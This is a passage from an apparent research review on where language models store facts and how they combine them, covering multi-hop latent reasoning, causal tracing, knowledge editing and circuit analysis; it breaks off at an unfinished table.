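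Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated this setup but varied each hop separately, using either a fact that training had combined with others or one that the model had seen only on its own. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the standard model and for a looped model, which runs the same four layers twice. The last column is for a looped model trained on natural-language facts from Wikidata.

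| First fact in training | Second fact in training | Standard model | Looped model | Looped model, natural language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | Perfect | 100 | 100 |
| Only alone | Combined | Improves late in training | 97 | 98 |
| Combined | Only alone | Near chance | 97 | 79 |
| Only alone | Only alone | Near chance | 84 | 66 |

The standard model failed when it had never used the second fact in a combination, but not when it had never used only the first fact in one. To examine how the model represented the bridge, Zhang and colleagues then replaced the bridge's activation in a two-hop question with one from a different fact that had the same answer. In the Tesla example, they would take the activation for 86 from a fact about someone else who died at that age. The replacement usually caused errors early in training, but it caused fewer as the model got better at new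 combinations. This suggests that the model had begun to represent an entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it.

Even with a consistent bridge, the upper layers still had to learn to use it. When the model answers a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict the last layer's activation from layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but less accurately for two-hop questions. Training on "element 86 is radon" alone would therefore teach the upper layers to output radon, but not to find radon from 86.

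The looped model avoids this because both passes use the same weights, so the second pass can in principle look up any fact the first can, with the bridge as the input. Answering a two-hop question therefore doesn't always require two copies of a fact. But a standard transformer has different weights in each layer, so it cannot reuse its early layers in this way.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

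If a model simply worked step by step, the bridge would become available before the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two-, three- and four-hop questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark built to test edited models. The study used Patchscopes on GPT-J and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to compare the layer where the first bridge became readable at the subject with the layer where the answer became readable at the last position.

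For two-hop questions in Llama 3, the bridge appeared on average at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1, which is the expected order. For four-hop questions, the order reversed, with the answer at layer 4.2 and the first bridge at layer 5.6. Among individual questions where both were readable, the answer appeared at an earlier layer than the first bridge in 37 percent of two-hop, 46 percent of three-hop and 70 percent of four-hop cases.

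A model that finds each entity from the previous one shouldn't have the fourth before the first. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many associated entities at once, including likely answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. On this account, a model can reach an answer step by step or recall it directly from the question. Leaving out other routes, their formula for the probability of the right answer after $n$ hops is roughly

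$$P(\text{answer}) \approx P(\text{steps}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i + P(\text{direct})\, p_{\text{direct}}$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that step $i$ works. Suppose that the step-by-step route has a weight of 0.6 and each step works 70 percent of the time, while direct recall has a weight of 0.4 and works 20 percent of the time. For two hops, the total is 0.37, and direct recall supplies about a fifth of it. For four hops, the total falls to 0.22, but direct recall now supplies more than a third. Longer questions may therefore rely more on direct recall simply because the step-by-step route has more chances to fail.

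The reversal may be weaker than it looks. Patchscopes is unreliable in early layers, where it often produces common entities such as countries, and some of these will match the right answer by chance. When Liu and colleagues kept only the tenth of readings that best matched the questions, the average gap for four-hop questions in Llama 3 shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8. In GPT-J, the first bridge still appeared well before the answer on average. Patchscopes also runs each activation through further layers of the model, which might themselves retrieve the answer from the bridge.

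An answer that is readable early may also have little influence on the output. To measure this influence, Liu and colleagues replaced activations in a normal run with ones from a run in which noise obscured the subject. In GPT-J, replacing early activations had a larger effect near the end of the question than at the subject. In Llama 3, the effect was much smaller near the end than at the subject, even though this model showed the clearest reversal. Its early answers may have been mostly guesses that the later layers did not depend on.

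The results are still hard to reconcile with a strict sequence of lookups for every question. They also provide another explanation for back-patching. Inserting a late activation into an early layer could give the model time to make the second lookup, as Biran and colleagues suggest, or it could only strengthen an early signal for the answer. Back-patching a different bridge could distinguish these explanations. If inserting an activation for 82 instead of 86 made the model answer "lead", it would have to be looking up the element from the number.

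### Combining new facts with old ones

Shortcuts are hard to rule out for facts a model learned in its original training, because nobody can check every training document. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements about fictional people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models to name the city where Russ's spouse was born.

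There were 693 such chains, and each question appeared in 30 wordings. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so the models could learn the type of task. On the other 243, the models could recall the single facts and could usually combine them when they used chain of thought. Without it, their accuracy was no better than chance.

Could the models have stored the facts in the wrong order? Balesni and colleagues point out that if each fact were in one random layer, the first would come before the second half of the time. Ordering alone should therefore leave accuracy at around 50 percent or higher. If instead each fact had $r$ copies in random layers, the model would fail only when every copy of the second fact came before every copy of the first, so the probability of a usable order would be

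$$1 - \frac{(r!)^2}{(2r)!}$$

This is 50 percent for one copy and 83 percent for two. Real facts aren't spread randomly over the layers, but if ordering were the only problem, accuracy would still be above chance.

They then controlled the order directly in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts only in layers 0 to 12 and the second facts only in layers 12 to 24. The model still could not combine them. In another experiment, they added a training objective that rewarded the model for making the bridge readable at layer 10. It learned to do this for its training questions but not for new ones, and its two-hop answers did not improve.

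The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. A shared document may let a model associate Russ with Showing directly, so only separate documents reliably test whether it can combine stored facts. When the facts are in the prompt, the model can attend to both without retrieving either from its weights.

The models could also combine a new fact with an old one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B the favourite programming languages of invented people, then asked who created a particular person's favourite language. The model had learned who created the languages in its original training. Over 17 sets of such facts, it recalled the new fact more than 99 percent of the time and the old one about 65 percent of the time. It answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with the 64 percent or so expected if it had combined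 the facts every time it recalled both. No document could have linked the invented people to the answers, so this is strong evidence of latent reasoning.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model may represent an entity differently as the output of one lookup and as the input to another. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches the model to produce "Hay", and learning where Hay was born teaches it to respond to "Hay" in the text, but neither teaches it to use the first result as the input to the second lookup. This is close to what Zhang and colleagues found in their small models, and it explains why putting the facts in the right layers didn't help.

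They don't explain why an old second fact makes such a difference. One possibility, based on the results of Wang and colleagues, is that the original training combined facts about programming languages in many ways, which made them available in later layers. It had far fewer opportunities to do this with facts about Hay. If this is right, a model should struggle when the first fact is old and the second is new. For example, a model that can already name the performer of "Imagine" might learn an invented fact about John Lennon but fail to answer a question that requires both.

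### Performance of recent models

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) measured how often newer models could combine facts from their original training. The Tesla question is one of its examples. A three-hop question might ask for the motto of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union matches an element's atomic number. The models had to answer immediately, and any words before the answer counted as an error.

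The questions make shortcuts difficult. They link unrelated subjects, so few texts are likely to mention both Tesla and radon, let alone answer this question. Each type of question has many possible answers, and always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5 percent of the time. The same limit applies to guessing the intermediate values. Greenblatt also left out descriptions that a model could treat as names. "The 17th US president" is such a common description of Andrew Johnson that a question about his birthday would need only one hop.

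The models could also recall the facts individually. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 percent of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8 percent of the full questions when it could reason in writing. The table shows percent accuracy without written reasoning. "Filler" means the prompt ended with the numbers 1 to 300, which contain no information about the question.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
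|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4 correctly answered only 9.7 percent of two-hop questions and 3.9 percent of three-hop questions, even with the prompt format that suited it best. Newer models were not always more accurate, as Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5. When the questions used a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31 to 52 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53 percent.

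The Gemini results are less certain than the others because users cannot switch off Gemini's reasoning. To work around this, Greenblatt started the model's answer, limited the response to 20 tokens and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt still puts the chance that hidden reasoning substantially inflated the scores at slightly under 10 percent. The low scores on harder questions make this less likely, since hidden reasoning should have helped with those too.

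Later models have continued to improve. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra was tested on a selection of multi-hop questions that GPT-5.6 Sol answered poorly without chain of thought. It did well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. The questions were chosen as instructive examples, so the results don't give an overall accuracy to compare with Greenblatt's figures.

Filler helps even though it cannot send the bridge back to an earlier layer. It gives the model more positions at which to work on the question, perhaps letting it attempt the same lookup several times. But it doesn't add layers, and there are signs that the fixed number of layers limits how many hops a model can make. Gemini's accuracy on three-hop questions was 0.57 times its accuracy on two-hop questions. The same proportional drop would have left about 19 percent on four-hop questions, but every model Greenblatt tested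 was at or near chance on them. This comparison is rough because the questions differ between levels.

Models were much better at retrieving facts in parallel than in sequence. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two numerical facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89.0 percent of the time and Opus 4.5 was right 85.7 percent of the time. When they had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, their accuracy fell to 36.0 and 7.3 percent. Both models almost certainly know the fact about the element that this extra step requires, but the step is hard because they have to retrieve the fact after working out the number. This matches the difference between comparison and composition in Wang and colleagues' small transformers.

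The number of layers does not limit the model in the same way when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables listing every possible answer for each hop, and repeated the tables and the question. The model then answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75 percent of the four-hop ones. It therefore had enough layers to follow several steps, at least when each step only required matching text. Retrieving a fact from the weights seems to need more layers, or earlier layers that the model has already passed.

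### Where the second fact has to be

If a model answers the Tesla question without a shortcut, at least one usable form of the fact about radon must be available late enough in the network for the model to use it after finding 86. That would be hard to explain if the model kept all its facts in a few early layers and could not reach them again.

The fact could still be stored compactly. The model might have one copy in early layers for direct questions and another in later layers for questions with a bridge, or it might use a single copy in later layers for both. Duplicate copies could explain the deeper alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found. But their prompts asked for only one fact at a time, so it is unclear whether the deeper layers also perform the second hop.

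A low score on two-hop questions is weak evidence that a model stores its facts only in early layers. The model may fail because it has no copy of the second fact in its later layers, or because that copy doesn't respond to the form in which the bridge entity arrives. In Balesni and colleagues' layer experiment, models failed even though the second facts were in later layers.

To test whether the model has one copy of the fact or two, researchers could disable parts of the later layers and ask both the Tesla question and "Which element has atomic number 86?" A model with a separate late copy should fail the Tesla question but still answer the direct one, while a model that uses a single late copy for both should fail both. The experiment would also need a control question that requires no second lookup, such as "How old was Tesla when he died?", to check that disabling those parts had not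 damaged the model's general ability to answer.

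## Is causal and explanatory knowledge stored in more places?

To explain why iron rusts, a model has to combine what it knows about iron, water and oxygen. Combining even two facts can use more of the network than recalling one, so explanations might well be less localized than attributes. Only a handful of studies address this directly, and most tested something simpler than an explanation, such as whether a statement is plausible or how a term is defined.

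### Tracing causes and effects

Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs*, make the most direct case that causal and explanatory knowledge is dispersed. They took 15,600 items in 23 relation types from ATOMIC, a commonsense knowledge base. About ten of the types concern causes, effects, reactions or reasons, and others concern things like where an object is or what it is made of. One prompt is "PersonX about to get married, as a result, PersonX wants to", and the expected answer is "live happily ever after".

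Huang and colleagues traced 2,300 items, 100 from each type, with a variant of causal tracing. They added noise to everything before the relation, restored one activation at a time and had the model generate an answer. The expected answers average 16 tokens, so there was no single probability to track. GPT-4 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 instead each rated how similar the model's text was to the expected answer, and the average rating became the layer's score. The researchers took the three highest-scoring layers to be where the model stores the knowledge.

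Huang and colleagues found commonsense knowledge mainly in the early and middle MLP layers, with some in other MLP layers, and scattered across most attention layers. It still appeared in both kinds of layer when they replaced "PersonX" with various names and kept only the locations that all versions shared. They conclude that models spread commonsense knowledge across MLP and attention layers but keep facts in a fixed set of MLP layers. However, they traced only one factual prompt, "Beats Music is owned by".

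Counting the top three layers also always gives three locations, even if the scores barely differ between layers. If the scores were pure noise, the chosen layers would be scattered across the whole network, which is close to what the study found for attention.

A map that pools many items can also make knowledge look scattered when each item depends on a single layer. If one item depends only on layer 6 and another only on layer 14, the pooled map shows both layers. Attribute facts can look scattered on such a map too, because the layer that tracing identifies can change with the wording.

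### Why a trace can look dispersed

The noise in this experiment covered a whole clause, such as "PersonX can tell PersonY that PersonY is being solipsist and insolent", whereas "Beats Music" is only two words. Tracing restores one position at a time, so if an answer draws equally on twelve noisy tokens, restoring one of them in an early layer recovers only about a twelfth of the lost information. Restoring a single position can recover more after attention has gathered information from the clause there. Long clauses should therefore reduce the measured effects of early MLP layers and make attention look important, even if an early MLP layer holds the relevant knowledge.

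Long answers have a similar effect. The model generates a 16-token answer one token at a time, and each token may depend on different layers. Even if each token depended on just one layer, the whole answer could depend on as many as 16.

The scoring probably adds to the scatter. Meng and colleagues subtracted the probability that remained after corruption, so an activation's score reflected only what it restored. Huang and colleagues used the raw similarity rating. If the corrupted model writes "others want to leave", and the judges rate its similarity to "others want to stop what they're doing" at 0.4, every layer scores about 0.4 before it has restored anything, which makes the whole network look involved.

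Many items also have several good answers. For example, someone about to get married may just as well want to book a band. Without any edits, GPT-J's answers scored 14.5 out of 100 for similarity to the expected ones. Huang and colleagues don't say that they excluded items the model got wrong, so some of their traces may track the recovery of an answer the model would not have given.

Some items require several facts. To predict how others react when PersonX calls PersonY insolent, a model needs to know what "insolent" means and have some idea of how people respond to insults. If it stores these two facts in different places, tracing should find both places, even if each is stored as compactly as the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The result would be accurate, because an explanation may consist of several facts, but it would mean that explanations use more facts, not that the model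 stores causal facts differently from other facts.

The dataset could have helped separate these possibilities, because it puts locations and materials into the same free-text format as causes and effects. If "located in the" produced as much scatter as "causes", the format would be a more likely reason for the scatter than causation. But Huang and colleagues describe one overall pattern for all 23 relations, without contrasting them.

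### Two readings of the same similarity

To check the tracing results, Huang and colleagues measured how much each MLP and attention layer changes what passes through it, using 1,150 facts and 1,150 commonsense items. They compared the vectors before and after each layer in two ways. One was cosine similarity. For the other, they converted both vectors into vocabulary scores, took the 50 top-ranked tokens from each and calculated the overlap:

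$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of tokens. If they share 10 of their 50 tokens, the overlap is 0.2.

The paper first assumes that layers with a similarity near zero have the greatest impact, because they change the vector most. When discussing the results, however, it takes a similarity near zero to mean that a layer is not very helpful. These two readings lead to opposite conclusions about which layers matter. For facts, MLP similarity was well above zero in the middle layers and near zero elsewhere. For commonsense items, it was near zero only in the early and middle layers. Attention similarity was near zero in most layers for both.

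| If near-zero similarity means that a layer | Facts depend on | Commonsense knowledge depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes a lot | MLP layers outside the middle, most attention layers | Early and middle MLP layers, most attention layers |
| Contributes little | Middle MLP layers, few attention layers | Late MLP layers, few attention layers |

Huang and colleagues' claim that commonsense knowledge is in early and middle MLP layers and most attention layers depends on the first reading, while their claim that facts are in the middle MLP layers depends on the second. Under either reading, attention looks much the same for both kinds of knowledge, so this experiment doesn't support the claim that commonsense knowledge relies more on attention than facts do.

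The measure would be hard to interpret even if it were defined consistently. A layer can change a vector considerably while handling grammar, without retrieving any knowledge. If the measure compares a module's input with its output, before the output is added to the residual stream, a cosine near zero is unremarkable. Two unrelated vectors with 4,096 entries, the width of GPT-J's residual stream, typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016.

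### Editing commonsense statements

Huang and colleagues also used these findings to build an editing method, the Dynamics-aware Editing Method (DEM). For each item, DEM edits the three layers whose input and output at the last token have a cosine similarity closest to zero, whereas MEMIT and a related method, PMET, edit the same layers for every item. DEM applies updates like those of MEMIT to both MLP and attention weights.

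The table shows results for GPT-J. GPT-4 judged how well the model's text matched the target. The last column is from a separate test of whether an edit carries over to other versions of the item, such as ones with different names. The last three rows each show results for DEM with one part removed.

| Method | Edited prompt | Other versions |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 14.5 | 7.2 |
| MEMIT | 45.6 | 21.8 |
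| PMET | 56.8 | 27.9 |
| DEM | 60.3 | 41.7 |
| DEM without choosing layers for each item | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| DEM without attention edits | 58.5 | 40.1 |
| DEM without MLP edits | 18.8 | 9.3 |

DEM outperformed MEMIT and PMET by a similar margin in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Choosing layers separately for each item helped mainly with the other versions, so the best layers to edit may well differ between items.

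The attention edits, however, contributed very little. Leaving them out lowered performance on the edited prompt by 1.8 points, while leaving out the MLP edits lowered it by 41.5, almost to its level before editing. By Huang and colleagues' own figures, commonsense knowledge can be edited almost entirely through the MLP layers, as facts can, although they call attention layers crucial for editing it. This doesn't settle where the model originally stored the knowledge, since edits can succeed in layers that tracing does not identify.

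The low scores don't show that the knowledge is dispersed either. MEMIT scored far higher on CounterFact, but that test only required the model to assign a higher probability to one short answer than to another. If a model gets each token right 95 percent of the time, it gets all 16 tokens of an answer right only 44 percent of the time.

### Judging what is plausible

One-word answers avoid several of these problems. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL on two datasets, PEP3k and 20Q. The models judged whether statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" are plausible, answering only "True" or "False". Without training on the task, GPT-2 XL was right 51 to 52 percent of the time, close to guessing, and causal tracing found no clear pattern.

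After finetuning, GPT-2 XL's accuracy rose to 77 percent on PEP3k and 74 percent on 20Q, and the traces became much clearer. When Gupta and colleagues added noise to the subject, the verb or the object in turn, early MLP layers had a strong effect at the last token of the corrupted part. On PEP3k, the effect was largest at layer 5 of 48 for subjects and verbs and at layer 12 for objects.

This looks like knowledge localized at three positions instead of one. But the number three depends partly on the method, because tracing attribute facts from the relation words had also shown early effects outside the subject.

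Guessing can distort a trace. If Gupta and colleagues had traced only the untuned models, which were guessing, they could have mistaken the lack of a pattern for dispersed storage.

Finetuning may also have created the compact pattern. The models had to learn a new way of responding, and training could have concentrated the judgement in a few layers even if the underlying knowledge was spread more widely. Changing a model's weights can change the results of causal tracing. After Gupta and colleagues corrected mistakes by editing MLP layers at the verb, restoring the verb's activation raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.468. In a model whose mistakes they corrected by further finetuning, the largest effect was 0.200.

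The best edits improved the judgements more than finetuning did. On new PEP3k statements, the best edit raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 76 to 92, while the better of two finetuning methods reached 81. On 20Q, the best edit raised the score from 76 to 88, while the better finetuning method reached 77.

But the edits hardly changed how the model classified the reasons behind a judgement. One test paired "Soil absorbs oil" with true statements that support it, such as "Soil is porous, so it can absorb oil". On PEP3k, GPT-2 XL labelled 31 percent of such statements as true before editing and between 31 and 36 percent afterwards, depending on which part of the sentence the edit targeted. On 20Q, the share went from 39 percent to between 38 and 42 percent. Editing a few layers can therefore change whether a model labels a causal claim as true while leaving most of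 its reasoning about the claim unchanged.

### Counting connections

Researchers can also use activation patching and ablation to identify a circuit, a set of connections between components that can produce a behaviour largely on its own. If a kind of knowledge is more dispersed, its circuits should be larger. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits for several kinds of knowledge in GPT-2 medium, using the relations that Hernandez and colleagues had collected to study linear decoding.

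They removed connections from the network one at a time and measured how much this lowered the logarithm of the right answer's probability. For a connection $e$ in a model $\mathcal{G}$, the effect is

$$S(e) = \log \mathcal{G}(o \mid s, r) - \log \mathcal{G}_{\setminus e}(o \mid s, r)$$

where $\mathcal{G}_{\setminus e}$ is the model without that connection. They kept the connection only if the effect was at least as large as a threshold $\tau$. The last column of the table shows how often the circuit alone still ranked the right answer among its top ten words, for facts on which the full model always did.

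| Relation | Kind | Connections | Answers kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's native language | Factual | 92 | 76 |
| Landmark's country | Factual | 278 | 60 |
| Country's language | Factual | 329 | 100 |
| Country's capital | Factual | 451 | 100 |
| Object's broader category | Commonsense | 102 | 68 |
| Person's place of work | Commonsense | 422 | 70 |
| Colour of a fruit's inside | Commonsense | 433 | 20 |

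The commonsense circuits averaged 319 connections and the factual ones 288, but the two ranges overlap almost completely, and two factual relations can differ by much more than the averages do. The commonsense relations are all attributes, so the comparison includes no causal relations. The circuit for the colour of a fruit's inside kept only a fifth of the answers, so its 433 connections are clearly not the whole mechanism.

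Circuit size also depends on the threshold, and a high threshold can make the most dispersed knowledge look the most compact. Suppose an answer depends on 100 connections, each of which lowers the log-probability by 0.01 when removed, and their effects add up. With a threshold of $\tau = 0.005$, the search keeps all 100. With $\tau = 0.02$, it discards them all, although removing them together would cut the probability of the answer by 63 percent. Yao and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 to find a suitable circuit size for each kind of knowledge.

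Work on discourse relations, which link one part of a text to another, comes closer to causation. In *Discursive Circuits* (2025), Miao and Kan gave a finetuned GPT-2 medium model prompts such as "Bob is hungry, so", each with two possible endings. The right ending was "he goes to the canteen" after "so" and "the canteen is closed" after "but". About 200 of the model's connections recovered around 90 percent of its preference for the right ending, averaged over 13 relations that included reason and result. Random sets of the same size recovered almost nothing.

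Reason and result shared 564 of their 1,000 most important connections, close to the 568 shared by two relations of contrast and concession, so there is no sign here that causal relations are unusually spread out. However, the prompt supplies both endings, and the word "so" indicates the relation. The model has to recognize which ending fits, and it can do much of this from the prompt, without retrieving an explanation from its weights.

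Finding a compact circuit also doesn't rule out others elsewhere. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) trained gates that turn attention heads up or down in Llama 3 models. Across syntax, commonsense and mathematics tasks, they found several small sets of heads that were each sufficient for a task, and a head's role depended on which other heads were active. All three kinds of task would therefore appear localized if a search stopped at the first sufficient circuit, but could appear dispersed if it pooled every circuit it found.

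### Definitions, associations and concepts

*Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (Bahador, 2025) draws a contrast much like that of Huang and colleagues. Bahador finetuned GPT-2 on 9,958 abstracts about epilepsy, then reported activation patching results for two questions. The first asked for a definition, "What is IEDs?", where IEDs are abnormal electrical patterns that occur between seizures. The second asked what IEDs are associated with, and the correct answer was an increased risk of seizures.

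The clean input was the question followed by the right answer, and the corrupted input was the question followed by a wrong one. At the last token, Bahador compared the average score of the right answer's words with that of the wrong answer's words. Because the model had already read an answer by then, this comparison measures which words it would produce next, not whether it could have recalled the answer from the question.

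Bahador calculated the recovery from patching a layer as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in scores. For the definition, patching the final output layer gave a recovery of 100 percent, which Bahador takes as evidence that definitional knowledge is localized. But the output of this layer is the set of word scores itself. Replacing it with the clean output restores any answer completely, wherever the model stored the knowledge.

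For the association, patching the first MLP layer moved the difference from −0.34 to 0.43, compared with 0.76 in the clean run. Bahador reports a recovery of 56 percent and concludes that this knowledge is distributed, but the formula gives $0.77 / 1.10$, or 70 percent. A further test patched what the paper calls a convolutional layer and moved the difference from −1.46 to −0.09, compared with 0.13 in the clean run. The paper reports 13.6 percent for this test, but that is the share still missing, so the recovery was about 86 percent. The layer has the same dimensions as the first matrix of a GPT-2 MLP layer, so it is probably not a separate kind of component.

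With this correction, the results show that one MLP matrix restores most of the association, the opposite of what the title suggests. They still don't support a general conclusion, because the study presents one question of each kind and patched the output layer only for the definition and the MLP layer only for the association.

In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) compared definitions with facts about individual examples in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Their main case was the concept "publisher". When they asked the model what type of thing a particular publisher was, tracing showed the usual early MLP site and late attention site. When they asked for the definition of "publisher", attention mattered in the early layers as well.

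A definition such as "company that prints and distributes pressed goods or electronic media" is a much longer answer than "publisher", so answer length could explain some of this difference. The two prompts also had noise on different words, and the main comparison covers only one concept.

Edits to definitions provide better evidence that the two kinds of knowledge are partly separate. Wang, Mao and colleagues gave each of 452 concepts the definition of another. After editing with ROME, the Llama 2 model predicted about 92 percent of the new definitions' tokens correctly, but it changed its answer about whether an example belonged to the concept only about a third of the time. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) found that ROME edits to concepts succeeded less often than the same number of edits to facts, and damaged the model's other abilities faster. Concepts may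 be harder to edit, but another possible reason is again that the edits must produce longer text.

### A fair comparison

A fair test would compare attribute and causal questions that are otherwise as similar as possible. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) provide part of the design in *For What Reason?*. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B pairs of sentences with the same number of words, such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ____ to run this morning", where changing "yet" to "so" changes the answer from "unable" to "able". They also included negative verbs, which reverse the answers, so the models could not succeed just by matching "so" with "able".

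Patching attention changed the answer when done at "so" or "yet" in early-to-middle layers, or at the last token in somewhat later layers. Patching MLP layers had little effect. Tracing from the relation words had given a similar result for attribute facts. The patching results show how the models used a causal cue in the prompt, but not where they stored knowledge about sleep and running.

The same method could test stored knowledge if changing a word altered a condition in the world instead of a connective. Rusting needs both water and oxygen, so "Does iron rust in damp air?" should be paired with an attribute question that also depends on two conditions, such as "Is the Louvre a French museum?"

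| Change | Attribute question | Causal question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Is the Louvre a French museum? | Does iron rust in damp air? | Yes |
| First condition | Is the Louvre a Spanish museum? | Does iron rust in dry air? | No |
| Second condition | Is the Louvre a French bridge? | Does iron rust in damp nitrogen? | No |
| Entity | Is the Prado a French museum? | Does gold rust in damp air? | No |

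Both questions have one-word answers, and each change replaces a single word. Researchers would still have to choose words that the model splits into the same number of tokens. If the model's training data is public, they could also match how often the key words appear together in it. The question about gold helps detect a model that outputs "yes" whenever the prompt contains "rust" and "damp".

Comparisons should match accuracy item by item. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 46 models and two groups of people on everyday causal questions. Both models and people were good at predicting that soup on a stove gets warmer when the stove is turned on. When the soup was on a table instead, both often failed to answer that it gets colder. Changing one word can therefore make a model fail a question it otherwise understands, and a trace would mix the two cases.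 A model should enter the comparison only if it answers all eight questions correctly, in several wordings and with similar confidence on both sides, since confidence may affect how localized a fact looks.

The next step is to run a changed question and replace the output of one layer's MLP or attention with its output from the original question. Let $M$ be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The share of the answer that layer $\ell$ restores, and a simple measure of how many layers contribute, are

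$$r_\ell = \frac{M_{\text{patched at } \ell} - M_{\text{changed}}}{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{changed}}}, \qquad N = \frac{\left(\sum_\ell r_\ell\right)^2}{\sum_\ell r_\ell^2}$$

with negative values of $r_\ell$ set to zero. If one layer restores the whole answer, $N$ is 1. If four layers each restore a quarter, $N$ is 4. Researchers should calculate $N$ for each question before averaging, so that two compact items in different layers don't count as one dispersed item. They should also patch groups of layers together, since a layer with a backup may have no effect on its own.

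A third set of questions should ask for only one attribute, such as "Is the Louvre in France?" If $N$ is higher for the two-condition questions but equal for the Louvre and for rust, the number of facts explains the spread. If $N$ is still higher for rust, and this holds over many matched pairs, that would be better evidence that causal knowledge itself is more dispersed. Studdiford and Lupyan found that neurons sensitive to the specific content of a question did more than abstract ones to make a model's answers resemble people's. A model may therefore handle rusting iron and cooling soup in different places, so the topics should vary widely.

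This would measure where the network uses the knowledge, not which weights store it. To get closer to finding those weights, researchers could disable the ones that matter most for telling damp air from dry air, then ask whether an iron nail rusts in damp nitrogen and whether paint protects it. If the model also fails these questions but still answers correctly about the Louvre, its answers about rust probably rely on something in common. If it fails only on dry air, it may have learned each answer separately, in which case there would be no shared explanation to find.

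## Do fact recall and reasoning depend on different parts of the network?

To decide whether an iron nail rusts in damp nitrogen, a model has to recall that rusting needs oxygen, then reason that the nail won't rust without it. If recall and reasoning depended on different parts of the network, explanatory knowledge could be more spread out than attribute facts simply because using it requires both.

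Researchers have directly compared fact recall and reasoning, though not with causal questions like this one. They have looked for a division between the two in models' weights, activations and training documents.

### Widely and narrowly used weights

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how poorly the model predicts text. Near the end of training, a small change $\delta$ to the weights $\theta$ affects the loss mainly through its curvature:

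$$L(\theta + \delta) \approx L(\theta) + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

The Hessian matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss. The curvature along a direction in weight space measures how much a small move in that direction raises the loss.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues used curvature to separate memorized text from more general abilities. For a single memorized passage, curvature tends to be high, because a small change to the weights can stop the model from reciting it. Averaging over many passages reverses this. Suppose that one direction in the weights supports grammar and has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 passages, while another supports a single memorized passage and has a curvature of 50 on that passage and zero on the rest. The averages are 1 and 0.05, so the average curvature is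 20 times lower for the memorizing direction.

Computing the whole Hessian is impractical. A weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces it with two much smaller matrices:

$$H_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top], \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$$

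Here $a$ is the vector of activations entering the weight matrix $W$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Merullo and colleagues averaged over about 20 million tokens. Let $u_i$ be an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$. The matrix $u_i v_j^\top$ is then a direction in weight space with curvature $\lambda_i \mu_j$, which is high when the inputs vary strongly along $v_j$ and the loss is sensitive to outputs along $u_i$.

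Any weight matrix is a sum of such components. The edit keeps a set $S$ of those with the highest curvature and deletes the rest:

$$\hat W = \sum_{(i,j) \in S} (u_i^\top W v_j)\, u_i v_j^\top$$

Merullo and colleagues kept enough components to account for 60 percent of the total curvature. If $G$ had eigenvalues 3 and 1 and $A$ had eigenvalues 4 and 1, the four components would have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first alone accounts for 60 percent of the total, so the edit would delete the other three.

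They applied the edit to OLMo-2 7B, in the two matrices through which MLP layers 23, 24 and 25 (of 32) read the residual stream. Before the edit, the model could recite nearly all of a set of memorized training passages word for word, and afterwards it could recite 3.4 percent. The table shows how the edit affected other abilities, with accuracy in percent.

| Task | What it requires | Before | After | Share kept |
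|---|---|---|---|---|
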